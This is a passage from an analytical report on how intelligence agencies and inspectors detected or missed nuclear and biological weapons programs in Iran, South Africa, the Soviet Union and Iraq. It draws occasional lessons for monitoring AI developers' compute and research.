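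Their evidence is also limited, because they saw only a selection of the archive, had no authentication expert with them, and could not read the Persian originals. They found the archive convincing because it was detailed and matched what was already public, but Iran calls it a fabrication. The files largely end in the mid-2000s, so they contain little about what Iran did afterwards.

If the archive is genuine, it allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same agencies were watching both Iran's production of nuclear material and its work on the weapon. Arnold and colleagues conclude that intelligence services and the IAEA had uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce nuclear material. They had also found that a weapon program existed, but had underestimated how advanced it was and how much foreign help it had received. Outsiders had known of one foreign weapons expert who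 assisted Iran, but Israeli officials now counted more than a dozen.

The largest item they had missed was a tunnel complex that Iran had dug at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, for making weapon components. Israel and the United States both knew the tunnel existed but had not connected it with the nuclear program. American analysts had made the same mistake with the reactor building at Al Kibar in Syria, and in both cases it took evidence from inside to correct it.

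Inspectors later obtained physical evidence of their own. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a second warehouse, and inspectors visited it the following year, after Iran had largely emptied it. The IAEA (2025) lists the site, Turquzabad, among three undeclared locations where inspectors found man-made uranium particles in 2019 and 2020. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the other two, Varamin and Marivan, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, as had Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran had cleared by early 2004 (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). Inspectors could still detect uranium more than 15 years after the work. Iran replied that its security authorities had found signs of sabotage or a malicious act behind the contamination.

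### What inspectors could reconstruct in South Africa

South Africa volunteered the history of its weapons program, so inspectors there had advantages they never had in Iran. Outsiders had long suspected the country of seeking nuclear weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had found an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa began dismantling its six weapons in July 1990 but disclosed them only in March 1993, after it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

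South Africa gave the IAEA a full history of the program and a list of the people who had worked on it. Inspectors easily confirmed that weapon work had stopped at the declared sites. They had no weapons to examine because South Africa had already recast the uranium parts into standard shapes for storage. Their main check on whether the country had built only six weapons was therefore to recalculate the enrichment plant's output.

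As part of that calculation, the inspectors worked out from the original records that the depleted uranium left over as waste contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts listed. Without that correction, some of the uranium-235 would have seemed to be missing. Measurements of samples supported the calculation, according to the National Research Council. The inspectors could have reduced the uncertainty a little further by measuring all 370 tons of the waste, held in about 600 cylinders, but the IAEA decided that the extra confidence was not worth the expense.

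The resulting margin, close to one significant quantity, came entirely from the uranium. Inspectors cannot draw up a similar balance for design work, because it has no measurable inputs that must match its outputs. Interviews and surviving papers can show that people did such work, but inspectors have no total to check this evidence against.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The American and Israeli governments disagreed in 2025, at least in public, about whether Iran had resumed weapon work. American agencies assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program suspended in 2003. Tollast (2025), in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb as Tehran reveals new*, quotes them as adding that pressure on Khamenei to reauthorize it had probably built.

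Israel drew a different conclusion. After the IAEA's report in May, it said that Tehran remained determined to complete its nuclear weapons program, and Netanyahu's office argued that only countries actively pursuing weapons enriched uranium to the level Iran had reached (Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*). Israel's case combined a finding about work in the early 2000s with evidence about enrichment, and neither proved that engineers were working on a weapon in 2025. The American assessment depended on knowing what one leader had decided, which outsiders had no way to check.

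President Donald Trump and the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, also appeared to disagree in June 2025 over how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon, although Gabbard insisted that they were saying the same thing, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025).

The disagreement resumed with the second war. Time (2026) reported that on March 4, 2026, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked. Two weeks later, Gabbard submitted written testimony that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 bombing. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reported that she did not repeat the finding aloud to the senators.

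That finding makes a two-week deadline harder to believe, but it concerns only the production of new enriched uranium. It does not show whether Iran had resumed work on a weapon, or what it might do with the uranium it already had. In November the IAEA still had no access to most of Iran's nuclear sites and could not settle either question.

### When missing the design work is tolerable

A common answer to these difficulties is that inspectors don't need to detect design work as long as they control the material. The IAEA's focus on material rests on this argument.

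Iran's program before 2003 supports the argument. If the archive is right, Iran had a finished design when it called the halt, but hardly any centrifuges running. Outsiders underestimated its weapon work for well over a decade, but no bomb took them by surprise. Moniz and Sherwood-Randall (2019), who were senior officials in the U.S. Department of Energy when it helped negotiate the 2015 deal, draw the practical conclusion in *Commentary on “The Iran Nuclear Archive”*. They argue that any serious plan must limit Iran's breakout time (the time it would need to produce enough material for a weapon) and include strict verification that does not expire.

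The argument fails if a state can get material without producing it. In 2007 American agencies could not rule out that Iran had bought enough material abroad for a weapon, or would do so. One document in the archive mentions a budget for such a purchase, though Arnold and colleagues found no details of how Iran hoped to buy the material. An observer watching only for enrichment plants and reactors would get no warning of such a purchase.

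It also fails if inspectors lose track of material the state already has. The National Research Council thought it very unlikely that a country under thorough monitoring could hide a complete weapons program, from uranium to finished bomb. But if the country had an undeclared stock, or could divert declared material unnoticed, the council thought weapons assembly was much more likely to escape detection. Iran has been close to that situation since June 2025, because inspectors can no longer verify its stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

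Once a state has the material, the time it needs to build a bomb depends increasingly on weaponization. In 2007 Iran had years of enrichment ahead of it, so an error about its design work made little difference to estimates of when it could have a bomb. With a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, it would need comparatively little further enrichment, and the remaining time would depend much more on weaponization, which outsiders see least well. The IAEA assumes in its conversion times that this work is already done, and the archive makes that assumption look less pessimistic for Iran than it did in 2015.

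The same condition would apply to monitoring AI by counting chips. Monitors could tolerate missing a company's research only while the company still needed more compute to use what it found. A developer that already runs large data centers resembles Iran in 2025 more than Iran in 2003.

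## The Soviet biological program, and the Iraqi one that inspectors exposed

Biological weapons programs need no scarce material that inspectors could track, so an observer who misses the laboratory work may have no other way to detect the program.

The Soviet Union ran by far the largest known biological weapons program, and expanded it just as it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Western agencies suspected the program from the 1950s onward and correctly identified several of its sites, but until 1989 they missed how big it was and how much of the work went on inside a supposedly civilian industry.

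### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

Soviet military scientists had worked on biological weapons since a secret decree set up the first program in 1928, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). By the late 1960s the country had a large nuclear arsenal, and its generals had lost some interest in biological weapons. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good Kremlin connections, with reviving that interest.

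In 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers began the modern Soviet program with a classified decree. The following April the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. In 1973 a second joint decree created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian industrial association. When the Convention came into force in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that the country had no biological weapons.

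Biopreparat's main purpose, according to Davis (1999) in *Nuclear Blindness*, was to hide weapons work that had previously belonged to the Ministry of Defense alone. Many of its plants made real medicines and veterinary products, some for export, but Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. A directorate of the Ministry of Defense funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work.

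Smithson, who visited 16 of the program's facilities and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, estimates that the whole program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. The table shows her breakdown.

| Part of the Soviet state | Facilities | Staff on weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Just under 40 | About 30,000 |
| Ministry of Defense | About a dozen institutes | About 15,000 |
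| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | About 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | About a dozen institutes | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 institutes | No figure |

The facilities in the table add up to about 75, well above Smithson's overall figure, perhaps because some institutes only contributed research. Davis also counts about 65,000 people in total but places at least 50,000 of them in Biopreparat, across 52 sites that included workshops and garages. Nobody outside Russia can settle the difference because, as Zilinskas notes, all Soviet documents on the program remain classified and what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Those people knew much less about the military institutes.

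Most of them knew little about Biopreparat either. New scientists usually thought they were taking ordinary research jobs. Some soon wondered why they had orders not to talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, and why nearby buildings had so many guards.

Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. Staff at the first level knew little beyond their own research. Officials told those at the second level that the research had a military use, but said it was purely to defend against an aggressive American program. One scientist threw up within minutes of hearing this. At the third level, officials told people that the work was offensive and outlined parts of it. Only scientists at the fourth level learned about specific weapons projects and some of the connections between them.

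Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute, so a typical researcher who reached the West could have described a laboratory but not the program it belonged to.

A single defector might expose a nuclear weapons program, but no senior member of the far larger Soviet biological program escaped until 1989. The KGB watched the workforce constantly, and only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad. Many of the others lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. A scientist who objected had no free press to go to and no legal protection, unlike the AI company employees who have spoken out in public. The size of a secret workforce is a poor guide to how soon someone will talk if its members cannot safely leave.

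### Suspicions before 1979

Western knowledge of Soviet biological work began with German intelligence. During the Second World War, German officers questioned Soviet prisoners about it. American forces captured two of these officers in 1945, and the two then passed on what they had learned. Zilinskas judges that some of this information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile.

German files also pointed to Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, as a test site. Overhead photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security consistent with a military facility. But in a 1965 report, American analysts declined to classify the island as a biological weapons test site. Its test grids looked small and ill-defined compared with American proving grounds and the Soviet chemical weapons proving ground, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away.

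The analysts correctly described what the photographs showed, but they wrongly expected a Soviet site to look like the ones they knew. The island was the program's open-air test site, but as late as 1986 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency listed it only as a "candidate".

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons because their effects were delayed and hard to predict. It thought that the Soviet Union had defenses, a research program and some ability to retaliate in kind, but that political considerations would strongly discourage it from using such weapons first. The assessment informed President Richard Nixon's decision that November to give up American biological weapons.

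Smithson calls the CIA "far off the mark". That seems too harsh for 1969, since by her own account Soviet commanders did think less of biological weapons in the late 1960s. The CIA's judgement became outdated about two years later, when Soviet policy changed, and by then Western governments had largely stopped looking.

Davis blames this on "nuclear blindness", the belief of successive governments that "only the size of the bang" matters. After the United States had abandoned its program and the Convention had opened for signature, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and transferred or retired their biological weapons experts. In 1979 a senior British official still called any biological threat nebulous.

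According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also found American intelligence reporting from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" in their 2012 book on the program. They found reporting from the 1980s only a little better. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified files, though an unknown number of reports remain secret.

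### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the symptoms looked more like those of inhaled anthrax, and Western intelligence agencies already suspected a military facility in the city of developing biological weapons, as Time's *New report on germ research* noted.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how American analysts learned of the accident. After press reports appeared, the analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted communications and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov. As at Al Kibar, the evidence had already been collected before analysts understood what it meant.

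They still disagreed about what it proved. In a secret 1980 paper, since published as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, an interagency committee found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons program at the facility. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident pointed to stocks of biological weapons, but saw too little evidence that the facility was producing them at the time.

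Even the committee's view was far from complete. The Sverdlovsk facility belonged to the Ministry of Defense, so the accident drew attention to the older, military part of the program and revealed little about Biopreparat.

Moscow defended the meat story for more than a decade. In 1986 Soviet officials presented it to a review conference of the Convention in Geneva and to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in Moscow. Meselson could test it properly only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team interviewed victims' relatives in the city and reexamined preserved organs with two local pathologists who had taken part in the 1979 autopsies.

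The team then mapped where the victims had been (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*). Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and the team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

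The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* put the number of deaths at 68, whereas Time had reported hundreds. Meselson called the findings "definitive proof". American agencies had therefore been right about the cause, but it took 15 years and a change of government to produce evidence that others could check. Even after President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the weapons program in 1992, Russian diplomats went back to blaming meat for the deaths.

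### Correct estimates that few people believed

American estimates improved in the 1980s. According to Smithson, intelligence reports identified at least seven military facilities as part of the program, along with the secret interagency council that supervised it. Analysts who read Soviet scientific literature suspected that other ministries were involved too.

All of this was broadly right, but it persuaded few officials. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. Officials could not tell the good guesses from the bad ones. A monitor who correctly warned of an AI takeoff might also fail to persuade officials unless outsiders could check the evidence.

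Satellite images could not supply the missing information. Analysts had to search a country of more than 8 million square miles. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, they could identify bunkers from above, but they could not tell from the outside of the main buildings that there was a huge weapons plant inside.

### Pasechnik, the visits and Alibek

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account disproved the view, common in London and Washington, that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. It also connected sites and organizations that analysts had seen only in pieces.

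Britain and the United States protested privately to Moscow in May 1990 and offered to settle the matter without publicity. Soviet documents that the journalist David Hoffman (2010) made public show that the leadership debated how to handle the cover-up. The Politburo approved a plan to invite British and American visitors, but only to facilities that staff had cleaned out first. Smithson reports that Mikhail Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons development and production should resume after the visits.

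American and British experts made their first visit, in secret, in January 1991. Soviet staff had memorized cover stories and hidden whatever they could move, but they could not hide the buildings. The visitors noticed specialized equipment, reinforced structures and safety containment far beyond what the work their hosts described would need. They saw seven facilities in visits during 1991, 1993 and 1994, and left convinced that their hosts had not told them the truth.

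That is good evidence that specialists on site can see through a prepared story, but weaker evidence that inspections can find a secret program, because Pasechnik had already told the visitors a great deal about what to look for.

A Soviet team visited American facilities in December 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the team got home. Military leaders asked the team's members for reports that would support keeping the program. But Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992, promised to end it, and severely cut the program's budget. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister said that offensive work had continued until that March.

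Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States later in 1992. He was one of the few people with access to information about the entire program, and he gave the CIA much more detail than it had ever had. American agencies thought he exaggerated in places, but they were also slow to understand what he told them. One scientist at the debriefings dismissed an important part of his account as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American program joined the sessions. Another Soviet scientist, Serguei Popov, said American intelligence officials did not debrief him until eight years after he arrived.

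In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a series of reciprocal visits, known as the trilateral process. The visits were supposed to include Russian military sites, but Russia never opened them. Its negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions first, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas in return. The process had ended by 1996.

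Smithson faults London and Washington for not putting enough political and economic pressure on Moscow. They wanted other things from Gorbachev and then from Yeltsin, and did not want to weaken either leader. By this stage their problem was access rather than detection, since both governments knew that the Soviet program had existed and had good reason to think that parts of it survived, but could not inspect them.

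The military institutes are still closed to outsiders, and Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. In 2025 the U.S. government assessed that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities it had inherited from that program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012. They thought Russia might be keeping up part of an offensive program. They also thought the situation might be better than people feared, since nobody outside knew what had gone on in the military institutes since 1992.

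### How inspectors exposed Iraq's program

Iraq's program was far smaller than the Soviet one. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it, under a handful of officials close to Saddam Hussein. International inspectors uncovered Iraq's program and not the Soviet one, even though a small staff in a few buildings should have been harder to find.

Intelligence agencies had warned of an Iraqi biological program since the late 1980s, but people who saw the intelligence at the time told Smithson that it relied more on probabilities than on evidence. The American-led bombing campaign of 1991 shows how much the agencies knew, because planners had to choose which buildings to bomb. Analysts looked for visible signs of a weapons site, such as multiple fences, guard towers and heavy-duty air handling.

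The agencies were right about Salman Pak and Al Taji. They also wrongly identified two sites as production plants, and bombs destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program. Al Hakam, the dedicated production plant, survived the war undamaged even though it stood alone in the desert behind heavy security. So did Al Daura, a civilian vaccine plant that Iraq had taken over for weapons work. The agencies knew about Al Daura, but it lacked the fences and guards they associated with weapons.

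After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs. Some of its inspectors realized on their first biological inspection, in 1991, that Iraq was lying. Iraq had cover stories ready for its plants, and that summer the head of the research team made scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. The inspectors needed four years to force Iraq to admit to its biological weapons program.

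The inspectors' best lead was that Iraq had bought about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, from a British company in 1988. The official buyer was the Ministry of Health, but hospitals need only small amounts to test patients' samples, and Iraq could not explain what it had done with the rest. The inspectors were comparing the amount imported with the amount they could account for, much as IAEA inspectors do with uranium.

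The method worked because foreign suppliers had records that Iraq could not alter. It would have worked much less well against the Soviet Union, which obtained most of what its program needed at home.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. On August 7 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the program's overseer, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then conceded that it had also filled weapons with them. The inspectors had extracted the first admission without a senior defector, but they needed one to get much further.

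UNSCOM's experience also improved the intelligence it received. The United States gave the commission satellite and spy-plane photographs, and at first American analysts objected when inspectors' findings contradicted their interpretations. The commission's chief, Rolf Ekeus, arranged for the two groups to review the images together. After inspectors described the buildings' interiors, the analysts interpreted the photographs better.

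### Whether biological inspections can work

Smithson argues that UNSCOM disproved the common belief that biological inspections cannot work, and wants the Convention to include them. Many governments take the opposite view. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

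The Iraqi case only partly answers that objection. UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with a mandate from the Security Council, and its inspectors could return for years. No government would accept such terms in an ordinary treaty. The inspectors were also never sure that they had found everything. Davis wrote in 1999 that the true scale of the program was still unknown and that UNSCOM had no confidence that Iraq had given it up.

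The inspections turned out to be more effective than Davis expected. In 2002, when UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years, American agencies stated with "high confidence" that the biological program was active and larger than before the 1991 war. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no active program. Smithson concludes that UNSCOM had effectively ended it in the 1990s, when inspectors destroyed Al Hakam and other key assets. The inspections had achieved more than anyone could confirm at the time, but they had not reassured the governments that relied on them.

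The record supports a narrower claim than Smithson's. Persistent inspectors with wide access can show that a government's account of its biological work is false. They have much more trouble showing that the account is complete, as they do with nuclear declarations, and the dual-use problem applies most strongly to that task.

### A treaty without a way to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention assigns nobody to check compliance. An earlier British draft had included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. Member states can voluntarily report on their activities, but no inspector verifies the reports. In its 1992 report, Russia claimed that the Soviet program had never achieved anything of military significance.

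States spent years in the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to fill the gap. The talks ended in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, Guthrie (2026) points out that biological weapons nevertheless did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. But a treaty that discourages most states from seeking a weapon may still provide no warning about the few that seek one anyway.

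In 2022 the member states put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block a result. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

The United States appeared to change its position in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, and Fluegel found no further action by December. Fluegel adds that specialists disagree about how much AI could help, but that none sees a way for it to fill the gap on its own.

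Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* says that by the end of the working group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, and that almost all of the sub-paragraphs on verification had formal agreement. Those sub-paragraphs list what future discussions of verification might cover rather than setting up a verification system, and none of the agreed text counts unless states accept the whole report.

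The remaining disagreements are old ones. Guthrie's daily reports, *WG9*, recount that early in the August session, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all member states equally. Delegates also remain divided over export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could contribute to weapons.

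The group has five working days left, from December 7 to 11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that created it, said in August that he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the group succeeds, its report will go to a review conference in 2027. The chair has asked delegates to find ways for that conference to put parts of the report into effect immediately, because the next opportunity would not come until 2032.

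## Counting across cases: misses and false alarms

Case histories can explain how outsiders miss a weapons program, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens, because people mostly write them about surprises. Several researchers have instead scored American intelligence estimates across many countries. The researchers disagree about whether the agencies more often overestimate or underestimate weapons programs.

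### Three counts that disagree

*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, compares what the United States believed about foreign nuclear programs with what later proved to be true. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It treats each country as one case and classifies American estimates of its progress as too high, too low or about right. Overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

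An overestimate in this sense is milder than a false alarm. All 16 states were thought to have tried for a bomb, and the agencies usually erred by thinking a program was further along than it was.

The study attributes overestimates mainly to policy. Montgomery's example was North Korea, which American officials warned about in more ominous terms in the early 2000s as relations between the two countries worsened. Montgomery doubted that North Korea had stepped up its uranium enrichment. In late 2010, Siegfried Hecker saw a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. That doesn't prove the earlier warnings were right, but it makes North Korea a less certain example of an overestimate.

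Alex Bollfrass searched government archives and reached nearly the opposite result. Bollfrass calculated in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Estimates tended to be better where the IAEA had stricter inspections, and worse for large programs and those that relied heavily on imports.

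A third count, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), covers American judgments between 1957 and 1966 about which countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the 199 testable judgments were correct. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* counts a judgment as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it didn't. Another 54 judgments were too vague to score because they used words like "could" or "might".

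Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Most early mistakes were false positives, often about friendly countries such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The first American spy satellites went into service in 1959, but they mostly photographed other countries, so the study attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their mistakes. Some recent evidence also suggests that such errors can be corrected. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their assessments.

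The three counts disagree partly because they score different things. Montgomery and Mount gave each country one verdict and included only countries thought to have sought a bomb. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, more than half of the judgments were that a country would not seek a bomb, and a correct judgment about Portugal counts as much as one about Israel. The overall score can therefore be high even when results on the hard cases are poor. For example, analysts were right in only one of three judgments about South Africa.

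Even an accurate estimate may not lead to action. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, reviewed eight cases and found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely why the United States failed to act effectively. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, for example, but policymakers had other priorities. Policymakers did act on early evidence about Taiwan and South Korea, because the politics of the time made them more sensitive to it.

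### Inspection systems with no known major failure

Baker reviewed the record of verification systems, rather than intelligence estimates, for three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system has no known major failure. For instance, the global sensor network for test bans detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

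Weaker monitoring systems did worse. Under basic safeguards agreements, the IAEA missed the sites in Iran, Iraq and Syria, as well as secret facilities in Libya, research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. But Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Either inspections deterred states from trying, or states that wanted a bomb preferred to build it elsewhere.

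A perfect record doesn't prove much when few states have tested the system. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three about one time in eight.

Iran is the main test of the Additional Protocol, and Baker counts it as a success because inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites. But at two of those sites they verified the violation more than 15 years after the work took place, far too late for a warning.

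### Programs that are in no dataset

All of these records share a selection problem, because they omit any program that nobody ever found. If ten states had secret programs and outsiders learned of six, a researcher could study only those six and might conclude that every program is eventually discovered.

Baker acknowledges this but doubts that there have been many well-kept nuclear secrets. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid.

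This reasoning is fairly convincing for finished nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for research that a state abandoned early, or for biological weapons, since the Soviet Union could hardly gain prestige from a program it denied having. It also would not apply well to an AI company, which could benefit from faster research without revealing how much faster that research had become.

The known attempts aren't a random sample either. Allison and Herzog describe how states choose a strategy based on their chances of being caught. If monitoring is strong, a state may build up its nuclear technology openly, under cover of a civilian program, and put off any decision to make a weapon. If monitoring is weak, the state is more likely to hide its work. Good monitoring therefore leaves fewer attempts to judge it by.

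False alarms can also go uncounted, because outsiders can rarely search a country thoroughly enough to prove that a suspicion was wrong. In Iraq they could, but only after an invasion.

### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The estimate also stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for producing them. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and programs. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991, and it found no evidence of biological stockpiles or mobile plants.

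The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, investigated the error. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for conventional rockets. The department was right, and evidence for its view was available at the time. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

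A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The CIA refused in September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The estimate even treated Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube as suspicious, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy a higher price, $19.27.

The department still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It rejected the tubes as evidence but cited other purchases, the reassembly of nuclear staff and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The agencies later withdrew the reporting about uranium from Niger because it was based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion.

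The judgment about biological weapons had an even weaker basis. Almost all the information about mobile plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department had not vetted him properly, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his story fitted what they already believed. Serious doubts about him emerged before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell.

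### How the earlier miss fed the alarm

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned how much enrichment work they had missed.

As late as December 2000, two years after UN inspectors had left, analysts still reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild. But they assumed that it wanted to, and they had little new information that could have changed their minds. By 2002, they also had to explain the tubes and other purchases, and they worried that they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991.

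The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, which led to what it called "a theory that almost could not be disproved". When Iraq truthfully said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the analysts, who all denied that it had. This is hard to reconcile with Montgomery and Mount's view that policy is the main cause of overestimates. Policy might still shape what analysts expect to find without anyone pressuring them, but in Iraq the memory of 1991 and a shortage of evidence explain much of the error.

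Cullen Nutt, a political scientist, argues that agencies often overcorrect in this way. According to the summary of his theory in *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019), an agency will accept weaker proof of a program if it has recently missed one, and demand stronger proof if it has recently raised a false alarm. Israel had missed Libya's nuclear program and was then quick to suspect Syria. The Americans had very similar information, but they had just been wrong about Iraq. Even after they saw photographs from inside the Al Kibar reactor, they had only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program.

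Bakich finds the theory plausible but incomplete. It implies that American agencies, having failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, would be quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but they were not. Nutt also tested the theory on only two countries' programs. Still, if the theory is right, an agency's error rate in one decade is a poor guide to its error rate in the next, because its last major mistake changes how it judges evidence.

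### How much silence should reassure

How much an observer should trust an alarm, or the lack of one, depends on three numbers. Nobody knows these numbers for real weapons programs, so the ones in this example are invented.

Suppose that a state has a 10% chance of running a secret program, and that monitoring raises a false alarm for 5% of the states that have none. The table compares monitoring that catches 90% of programs with monitoring that catches 30%, using 1,000 such states, 100 of which have a program.

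| | Catches 90% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Programs detected | 90 | 30 |
| Programs missed | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| No program and no alarm | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a program after an alarm | 90 of 135, or about 67% | 30 of 75, or 40% |
| Chance of a program after silence | 10 of 865, or about 1% | 70 of 925, or about 8% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of a program before anyone looks, *d* the share of programs that monitoring catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

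Chance after an alarm = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Chance after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

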